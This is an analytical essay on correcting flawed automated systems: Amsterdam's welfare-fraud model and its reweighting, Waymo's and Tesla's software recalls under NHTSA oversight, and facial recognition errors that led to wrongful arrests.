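The base rate in each group, the share of applicants whom staff judged investigation-worthy, can also be calculated from the table. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 137, which was 25.86% of those whose papers were in order. About 530 Dutch applicants therefore had their papers in order, and the other 470 were investigation-worthy, a base rate of about 47%. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants (177 divided by 0.4388) gives about 403 with their papers in order and a base rate of about 60%.

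Because of this difference, the measures cannot all be equal across the two groups. The false positive share equals the false positive rate (FPR) multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the base rate, because only people whose papers are in order can become false positives. Suppose Amsterdam had reached its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 15% of each group. Only 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had their papers in order, so the chance of a flag for these people would have been 28% if they were Dutch and 37% if they were not.

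A more general equation brings in the reliability of the flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published it in a study of scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of investigation-worthy cases that the model catches. The equation follows from these definitions. In a group of N people, the model catches TPR × p × N true positives, and for each of them there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. Dividing the total number of false positives by the (1 − p) × N people with nothing wrong gives the false positive rate.

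If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rates can differ only because of p / (1 − p). That factor is 0.89 for Amsterdam's Dutch applicants and 1.48 for the others. Suppose that, in both groups, two-thirds of a model's flags were right and it caught half of the cases worth investigating. Its false positive rates would be 22% and 37%. That gap is nearly as large, in proportion, as the one in the table, although the model would work equally well in each group.

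Chouldechova was explaining a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which sold the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both were right about the numbers. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to produce unequal rates of at least one kind of error.

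*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. The first of its three conditions is that the score is well calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 turn out to be positive cases. The other two are that positive cases have the same average score in each group, and that negative cases do too. All three can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and they can nearly hold only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The theorem applies however someone arrives at the scores, so replacing the model with a caseworker doesn't avoid it.

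Mathematically, reducing bias on one measure does not have to increase it on another, although Lighthouse Reports compared the problem to a game of whack-a-mole in which it always does. A perfect model would have flagged nobody wrongly, and it would have flagged 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants, a smaller gap than the first model's. Greater accuracy can therefore narrow all four gaps at once, although it cannot close the gap in the share flagged while the base rates differ. A city can also equalize any single measure, which was all Amsterdam set out to do.

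### The correction

The team used a method called reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts during training but leaves the records and labels alone. The standard formula comes from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. The weight for a case is the share of such cases one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the share actually in the data:

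weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In an invented example of 1,000 applicants, 400 of the 800 Western applicants and 120 of the 200 non-Western applicants merit investigation, which is 52% overall. If that rate held in both groups, 104 non-Western applicants would merit investigation instead of 120, so each of the 120 gets a weight of 104/120, or 0.87. The other 80 non-Western applicants each get a weight of 1.2. Western applicants get a weight of 1.04 if they merit investigation and 0.96 if they don't. The model is then trained on weighted data in which both groups have a rate of 52%.

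Amsterdam followed this pattern, giving more weight to Western cases that were worth investigating and less to those that were not, and doing the reverse for non-Western cases. In the city's tests, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The public register entry described the model as more equal than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

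The team had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened after the correction. The city had not tested for this gap, which Lighthouse Reports found later.

Smart Check had no information about nationality, so it could not lower the scores of non-Western applicants directly. Reweighting could only change the curves for assets, addresses and the other features, and each change affected everyone with those characteristics, regardless of nationality. This makes the effect on parents less surprising.

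Simulations by Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give an idea of who such a correction can make worse off. They generated 3,000 artificial datasets with known answers and trained models on them with and without Kamiran and Calders' weights. In one version, a minority making up a fifth of the population had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for the majority. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups in the share of cases missed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority, where the share rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed this increase.

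Ionescu and her colleagues had medicine in mind, where a missed case leaves a patient untreated. In welfare screening, a missed case spares someone an investigation, and the burden falls on the group with the lower base rate, which the corrected model flags more often. In Amsterdam that group was the Dutch applicants. The comparison is only approximate, because the simulated models were given each person's group and Smart Check was not.

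### The pilot

From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and its flags could now lead to investigations. Bias returned, mostly in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants.

The pilot also failed in its main aim of reducing the number of investigations. Investigations increased, and the share that found a problem barely changed from what caseworkers had achieved. Even without any bias, the pilot would have increased the harm the city had set out to reduce, because more people had investigators going through their affairs for no reason.

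In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports, the whole project ended in the fall of 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What went wrong

Amsterdam had picked one fairness measure, the false positive share, and the corrected model missed the target on that measure. The pilot's result therefore can't be explained by the conflict between fairness measures, which no engineer can remove while base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

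The model flagged too many people for a simpler reason. A model estimates how common positive cases are from its training data, and more than half of Smart Check's training cases were positive. Suppose that only 7% of real applications deserve investigation, and that they otherwise resemble the training cases. An applicant with a score of 0.56 then has about a 9% chance of deserving investigation, rather than 56%. The threshold was too low for the people it was applied to. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not necessarily have made the remaining mistakes fall evenly on men and women.

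Better training data would have taken longer to collect. The 3,400 cases came from past investigations, so they contained little information about the kinds of people caseworkers had never thought to investigate. The usual remedy is to examine a random sample of applications. At a rate of 7%, fully investigating 1,000 random applicants would needlessly trouble 930 people. Reviewing their files without contacting them, as the city's experts did before the pilot, would be less intrusive but would probably miss some errors.

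The labels are the hardest part to repair because they affect both the model and its test. The city could have defined "investigation-worthy" more strictly and had two employees judge each case separately, without seeing the applicant's name. Instead, a flag counted as false when staff judged it false. If staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, they would have upheld more of the flags against those applicants, and the model would have appeared biased against the Dutch.

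Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but enforcement staff elsewhere in the Netherlands may treat people differently by background. An internal analysis at the national benefits agency UWV found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, as Gore-Langton reported in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (2026). In Amsterdam, the pilot model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as caseworkers had before it. One possible reason is that both results depended on the same kind of staff judgment.

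Several other explanations fit the reversal equally well. The reweighting may have overcorrected, if the two nationality groups differed less among real applicants than in the training cases. Applicants in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those in 2021. Bias in the first and corrected models was measured on different applicants at different times, and only the pilot had consequences for anyone. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the same applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, they did not, so the city had no human decisions from those months to compare with the model's.

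Chance could also explain some of the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have helped show whether the bias was stable. It would also have meant using a model that might discriminate to screen people who had not agreed to the experiment.

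### Whether the city should have built it

De Koning and others on the team saw the results as a reason to keep working. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had helped build Smart Check, pointed out that stopping was also a choice, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city had already found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, given that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

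Their argument is strong on fairness, where the caseworkers had no obvious advantage, but weaker on results, because the model led to more needless investigations. A city might reasonably accept a biased model in place of biased staff if the model spared people such investigations.

Before the pilot began, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular postal codes. He warned that such biases would be hard to detect. The result for parents partly supports his warning, although such biases are also hard to detect in caseworkers, whose decisions are even harder to test.

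De Zwart's deeper objection was that a government should not use data about people's past behavior to judge what they will do. Correcting the weights or the threshold could not resolve this objection, even if the pilot had been perfectly balanced. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients, reached a similar conclusion in March 2022. It told the city that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council had already persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age.

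Amnesty International wants to ban governments from using risk-profiling algorithms, and wants agencies to stop using them before any ban takes effect, as van Trigt reported in *Amnesty International* (2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organization that reviews such systems, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions. The advisory committee for its *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* accepted age as a criterion for choosing which welfare recipients to re-examine, although Amsterdam had ruled it out. The committee considered xgboost, a more complex training method, too hard to explain.

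De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anyone it flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator. Bodaar, a former fraud investigator, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Caseworkers went back to screening applicants, and by June 2025 the city had postponed its promised report on the caseworkers' biases several times.

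## Recalled driving software: Waymo and school buses, Tesla and inattentive drivers

Amsterdam could drop its model after a three-month pilot and go back to caseworkers, but companies that make driving software usually repair it while the cars stay on the road, and can do so quickly. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs its own robotaxis and can update thousands of them within two weeks. Tesla sells its cars to the public but updates them over the internet. Both companies fit the premise that makers can change a system centrally and cheaply. American regulators can also formally ask whether the harm stopped after a change.

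### Recalls and recall queries

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety in the United States. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the agency and repair it for free. The law calls this a recall, even when the repair is a remote software update. NHTSA can build a case for a recall by opening a preliminary evaluation, in which it collects reports of a problem, and then a more thorough engineering analysis.

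The manufacturer then reports each quarter how many of the recalled vehicles have received the repair. These reports count installations, so a car counts as repaired even if the update doesn't fix the defect. If crashes or complaints continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the repair was adequate. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the repair failed.

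### Waymo's update and the violations that followed

Every state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped with its stop arm out. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side, past the stop arm, while students were getting off. On 17 October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened already.

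The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its bus-camera footage, although no bus driver there had reported a Waymo car (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). The cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*).

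Waymo's engineers traced the behavior to a conflict between the rule to wait for a stopped school bus and the rule to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a software release of 20 August, widely deployed in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the road. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that waiting took priority.

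Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered the November update, which the cars already had, so it changed nothing on them. The update and the recall were one repair, although the district describes them as two in its statements.

The repair also addressed only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the earliest for an incident on 25 September. It dated the first known case of any kind to 22 September, but Austin's violations had begun in August. Waymo's account therefore omits at least seven of the district's 19 violations, and the earliest ones probably had another cause.

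*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter Austin ISD's lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, reports an average of 1.5 violations a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place, and in one of those a student was still in the road. These five are weaker evidence against the update than they seem, because they all happened by 14 November, while Waymo was still installing it. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

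Later violations are harder to explain away. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24 (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Five of these happened in the two months after mid-November, or about 0.6 a week. Waymo said there had been "material improvement" since the update. The lower rate supports this, although school holidays account for part of the fall.

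The January violation had a different cause from the one in the recall report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Michigan who advises cars in unclear situations, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Changing how the car weighs two traffic rules could not have prevented this violation, because the wrong information came from the remote assistant, who was part of Waymo's system.

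On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the company's fleet (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and why incidents continued. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA is keeping the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

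Without that total, it is hard to tell how much the update helped. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 20 buses in the three months before the update and 30 in the twelve months after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than 60%. But even a drop that large would not support Waymo's statement to the regulator that the update fixed the problem.

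Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March 2026. If so, later changes may have succeeded where the November update fell short. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone films the car and the police issue a ticket, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that period.

### Why a simple rule is hard to repair

Drivers must stop for a school bus with its signals on and stay stopped until the signals go off. A programmer could write that rule in a line or two of code, but the code would need as input whether there is a school bus ahead with its signals on, and no sensor measures that directly. The software has to infer it from camera images and other readings, using models trained on examples. The bus may be an unfamiliar make, a truck may hide half of it, or low sun may wash out its lights.

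The software also has to handle conflicting rules. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) gives the example of a delivery truck that stops in the road. The driver behind it is not supposed to cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic. Most people cross the line, and Waymo's cars now do the same. A car that sometimes breaks a rule to keep traffic moving also needs to recognize when it must not, and a school bus loading children can look much like any other large vehicle blocking a lane.

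Changing one part of such a system can cause problems in another. Waymo's cars had the feature for not blocking buses before August 2025, and the company says it caused no trouble at school buses until engineers changed the prediction method. Human drivers who get better at predicting what other cars will do do not usually get worse at handling school buses.

Tests can easily miss a rare failure. If a car wrongly drives on in one of every 100 encounters with a stopped bus, it has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 test encounters without a mistake, and a car that fails once in 1,000 encounters has about a 95% chance. A short session in a parking lot can supply useful examples for training, but a clean result from it would hardly distinguish these two cars. A large fleet on real roads will soon reveal the difference, but only after its cars have wrongly driven past more stopped buses.

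### Ticketed drivers and updated fleets

Waymo received 24 of the more than 7,000 violations the Austin school district had issued since the start of the school year. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Waymos "were not learning." He compared them with the people cited in the first semester, about 98% of whom did not receive a second citation.

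The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that drivers learned from their first ticket. Austin has about a million residents, so 7,000 violations is fewer than one per 100 residents, and most cited drivers would probably have avoided a second ticket that semester even if the first had taught them nothing. People who meet a bus every morning run a higher risk, and some of them surely did learn, but the figure alone doesn't show how many.

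The comparison is also between individuals and a company, because the district mails each citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which for every robotaxi is Waymo. Counting violations by car instead would be misleading because the cars run the same software. If each of the 24 violations involved a different car, that count would show no repeat offenders. But a fault in one Waymo car is usually present in the others, whereas one person's lapse is weak evidence of how the next driver will behave. The August release reached the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo received 12 citations for cars running it within two months.

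Pickford's underlying complaint is therefore fair. Every car in a fleet is supposed to benefit from one car's mistake, but in Austin the mistakes continued for months after Waymo knew about them. Claims Journal links to reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, so the number of violations could grow even if each car commits fewer.

### A persistent fault in a safer car

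Waymo's overall safety record is good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles showed its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo's cars could have a serious fault around school buses despite that figure, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes. Waymo reported no collisions related to the recalled behavior, but such collisions are rare among human drivers too. Vehicles other than the buses themselves struck and killed 36 children near school buses nationwide from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA figures quoted by FOX 7 Austin. A robotaxi fleet could pass buses as often as human drivers do and go many years without killing a child, so violations are a more useful measure of this repair than crashes.

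The safety record partly supports Waymo's refusal to suspend service. If its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, passengers who switch to human drivers at school hours face more danger, as do the pedestrians around them. But the district was asking for a suspension of about eight hours on school days, which was certain to stop the violations during those hours, and no software update had done that.

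Waymo has accepted this kind of restriction elsewhere. After its cars had trouble with freeway construction zones, it restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June 2026, and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its recall report (Waymo, 2026). In November it recalled 4,488 cars after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the cars are staying off freeways for now because Waymo has no final fix. Waymo loses some trips, but the restriction protects people even if the engineers have not found every cause.

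### Tesla's recall for inattentive drivers

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla has repeatedly said that the system does not make its cars self-driving, Insurance Journal reported, but many drivers stopped paying attention. A three-year NHTSA investigation found that safety issues with Autopilot had contributed to at least 467 collisions and 14 deaths between January 2018 and August 2023, according to NBC Connecticut.

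On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, covering every model equipped with Autopilot. It described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". With that wording, Tesla accepted that a maker can be responsible for misuse it should have foreseen. An inattentive driver is easier to guard against than someone who deliberately works around a safeguard.

The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

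| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers lose track of which functions are on | An optional setting that turns steering and cruise control on with one pull of a lever |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic controls, such as stop signs |
| Drivers stop attending as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop attending later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutoffs |
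| Drivers may miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The optional setting addressed a particularly dangerous confusion. Before, a driver who accidentally nudged the wheel turned off automatic steering but left cruise control on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering. With the new setting, a nudge turns off both, and the car slows noticeably, which alerts the driver to take over.

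NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 on 25 April 2024, less than five months after the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. In nine, the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost grip on a slippery road. The other five followed the accidental nudge that the optional setting was meant to make safer.

The agency also tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered. Its engineers found no difference in when the old and new software began warning an inattentive driver. They did not test cars with a working camera, where the update may have done more.

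A more basic weakness was that the optional setting was off on cars already in use until the owner found it in a menu. NHTSA's testers could also switch it off again while driving. Owners who don't realize they are confused about Autopilot have little reason to look for a setting that prevents the confusion.

The number of crashes alone does not show that the remedy failed. The earlier investigation had found about seven crashes a month, and 20 in four and a half months is a lower rate. But the two counts came from different kinds of searches, the number of Teslas on the road had grown, and some cars received the update late. A proper comparison needs crashes per mile driven on Autopilot, with and without the remedy. NHTSA asked Tesla for those mileages by week. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), Tesla requested confidential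 treatment for its entire first response, so the public file contains no version of it.

Installation, by contrast, is almost complete. By May 2024 Tesla had updated 1,821,966 cars, or 90% of those recalled. By January 2026 it had updated 2,007,492, or 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These totals include cars whose owners never turned on the optional setting.

The query appears to be still open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. The latest dated entry in its file seems to be an extension NHTSA granted Tesla in August 2024 (NHTSA, 2024), and the agency does not appear to have published a closing document. Such delays are not unusual; NHTSA's *Loss of Power Brake/Steering Assist Post Recall 22V089 Inspection* (2026) shows that an unrelated query about power brakes and steering ran from February 2024 to May 2026. Until the agency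 publishes its findings, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can say whether the remedy reduced crashes.

### A probe that closed after six updates

NHTSA was more easily satisfied with another Tesla feature, Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner move an empty car around a parking lot with a phone. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in January 2025, covering an estimated 2,585,000 cars, and closed it on 3 April 2026. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) counts 159 incidents and 97 crashes, mostly into gates, parked cars and short posts, with no injuries.

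Tesla sent owners six updates during the investigation. Some helped the software detect when snow or condensation was blocking a camera, after two cars had driven across snowy lots into parked vehicles. Others improved detection of gates and other objects. Tesla could correct these specific perception faults without asking owners to behave differently.

NHTSA said it closed the case because incidents were rare, at a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions, and the damage was minor. That does not establish that the updates worked. NHTSA published no comparison of crash rates before and after them, and it noted that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Many of the crashes happened because the person holding the phone couldn't see all the way around the car, which better detection of blocked cameras would not change. A similar failure rate around school buses would be far more serious.

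### Faults in the machine and faults in its use

A company can test a software repair by replaying recorded drives through the new version and checking what the car would have done, but it cannot test how drivers will respond to a new warning this way. A louder or larger warning may work for a week before drivers stop noticing it. A commentator quoted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* said that drivers can keep their eyes on the road and still be "a million miles away" mentally. Cameras and sensors can check where a driver is looking or whether her hands are on the wheel, but these are proxies for attention.

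Better steering prevents some crashes, but it can also make this problem worse and so may cause others. A driver who has to correct the steering every few minutes stays alert. After months without needing to intervene, she learns that nothing happens when she looks away.

Most real systems combine software faults with human error. Waymo's cars have no driver, but a remote worker's wrong answer led one to pass a school bus. Tesla's recall concerned inattentive drivers, but the company also released separate software updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes. NHTSA asked why Tesla had not included those updates in the recall.

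Tesla could have gone further and made Autopilot unavailable in places where it is riskier, much as Waymo kept its cars off freeways. Tesla's software already applies stricter checks when a car approaches traffic controls off the highway, so it can detect at least some of those places. Blocking Autopilot there would have protected people even when a driver ignored every warning, but it would also have taken the feature away from owners who use it carefully. It would not have helped with drivers who look away on the highway.

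## Facial recognition in policing: better accuracy and continuing wrongful arrests

A detective can ignore the instruction that a facial recognition match is only a lead, just as a driver can ignore Tesla's warnings. The software has become far more accurate since 2018, partly because outsiders measured and published its errors, but American police have kept arresting people it wrongly matched to a crime.

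### An audit that companies acted on

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of officials from three African and three Nordic countries, according to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021). All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates as high as 34.7%, a figure that *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) also cites. For lighter-skinned men, no program was wrong more than 1% of the time.

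The companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on those versions and on products from two companies the first audit had left out. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
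| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had error rates similar to those the named companies had originally. Publicity therefore probably did more to reduce errors than general progress in the field. But Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs as the first audit, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to other faces.

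These programs sort faces by sex and do not identify anyone, so their errors could not lead police to the wrong suspect. Police use a different kind of software, which has its own pattern of errors.

### Error rates by group

Face recognition software compares two photographs and scores their similarity. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software reports a match. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people.

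The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested hundreds of facial recognition programs. In 2019 it found that most were more accurate for some groups than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares error rates by age, sex and race in a table dated March 2025.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarizes the results. The best program wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Across the ten best programs, the false positive rate was on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

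The most extreme ratios are unreliable because NIST has fewer pictures of narrow groups, such as elderly West African women. Some pictures may also have the wrong name, which makes a correct match look false, and such errors may be more common in some countries' records. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the federation that the gap between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. The company benefits from a low figure, but NIST's passport-style photographs also differ from those police use.

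Some companies have narrowed the gap from one version to the next, while others have let it widen. At least part of the gap is therefore a design fault.

### One face against millions

A phone compares its owner's face with one stored face. A police search compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe, with every picture in a database and returns a list of candidates. Every comparison is another chance of a false positive, so the expected number of false matches is

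expected false matches = N × f

where N is the number of photographs in the database and f is the false match rate for a single comparison. With ten million photographs and a rate of one in a million, a search returns ten false matches on average. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 11 candidates. If he isn't, all the candidates are innocent.

A system with a false match rate ten times lower, one in ten million, would return one false match from the same database. But if the database grows to 100 million photographs, the search would again return ten false matches.

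With good photographs, accuracy has improved faster than that. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best program in NIST's tests made a false identification about once in every 300 searches of a database of 1.6 million mugshots. That implies roughly one false match per 500 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of ten million mugshots would return a false match about one time in 50.

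Those probes were also mugshots, whereas a security camera often records a face from above, in poor light, half hidden by a hat. Even with photographs from a kiosk, which are much better than security camera images, one leading program missed the right person about one time in 30, instead of one in 500. When true matches score low, an investigator can lower the threshold to find more of them, but the list will then include more strangers. Some searches apply no threshold and return the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance.

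### How Detroit police arrested the wrong man

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole watches worth about $3,800 from a store in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a blurry still from the store's security video through a database that included driver's license photos, and the software returned an old license photo of Robert Williams. The Federation of American Scientists prints the two pictures side by side, and it is hard to tell whether they show the same person.

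A detective then showed a line-up of six photographs, including one of Williams, to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the video. She chose Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

The line-up added almost no evidence beyond the software's match, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video and the contractor then picked the photograph that most resembled that man. In a larger database, the best wrong match is likely to look more like the culprit, so a witness is more likely to make the same mistake as the software.

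The police had no evidence against Williams that was independent of his face, such as a phone record placing him near the store or the discovery of the stolen watches in his house. Williams later found a video he had posted from his car around the time of the theft.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition by March 2026, most of them of black people. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. Both figures are minimums, because suspects may never learn that a face recognition search led police to them. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests using the technology in the first five years they had it, so the known wrongful arrests are a small share of the total, but nobody knows how many more went undocumented.

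Wrongful arrests have continued even as the software has improved. In July 2025, federal marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. Police suspected her of bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home, and she is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

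### Changing the rules in Detroit

Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay $300,000 and restrict how its police use facial recognition. Officers may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. They also need independent evidence linking a matched person to the crime before they put that person in a photo line-up. The department also agreed to train officers in the technology's weaknesses, including its higher error rates for people of color, and to review every case since 2017 in which it had used a match to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

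These rules protect people no matter how accurate the software is. A better program might not have returned Williams's picture but would sometimes return somebody else's by mistake. A detective who has to find independent evidence would probably discover the error in either case.

Detroit's earlier, weaker policy had treated matches only as leads since 2019, but police still arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023 after a false match and a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, unlike the woman in the surveillance footage. The 2024 terms restrict line-ups as well as arrests, which closes the gap that this case exposed.

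The number of wrongful arrests is weak evidence of whether the new terms have worked. Detroit's three publicly known wrongful arrests from facial recognition happened between 2019 and 2023, before the settlement. At that rate, there would be about a one in five chance of two years without another, even if the new terms had no effect. The review of old cases and the court's supervision may matter more, because they let outsiders check whether detectives comply.

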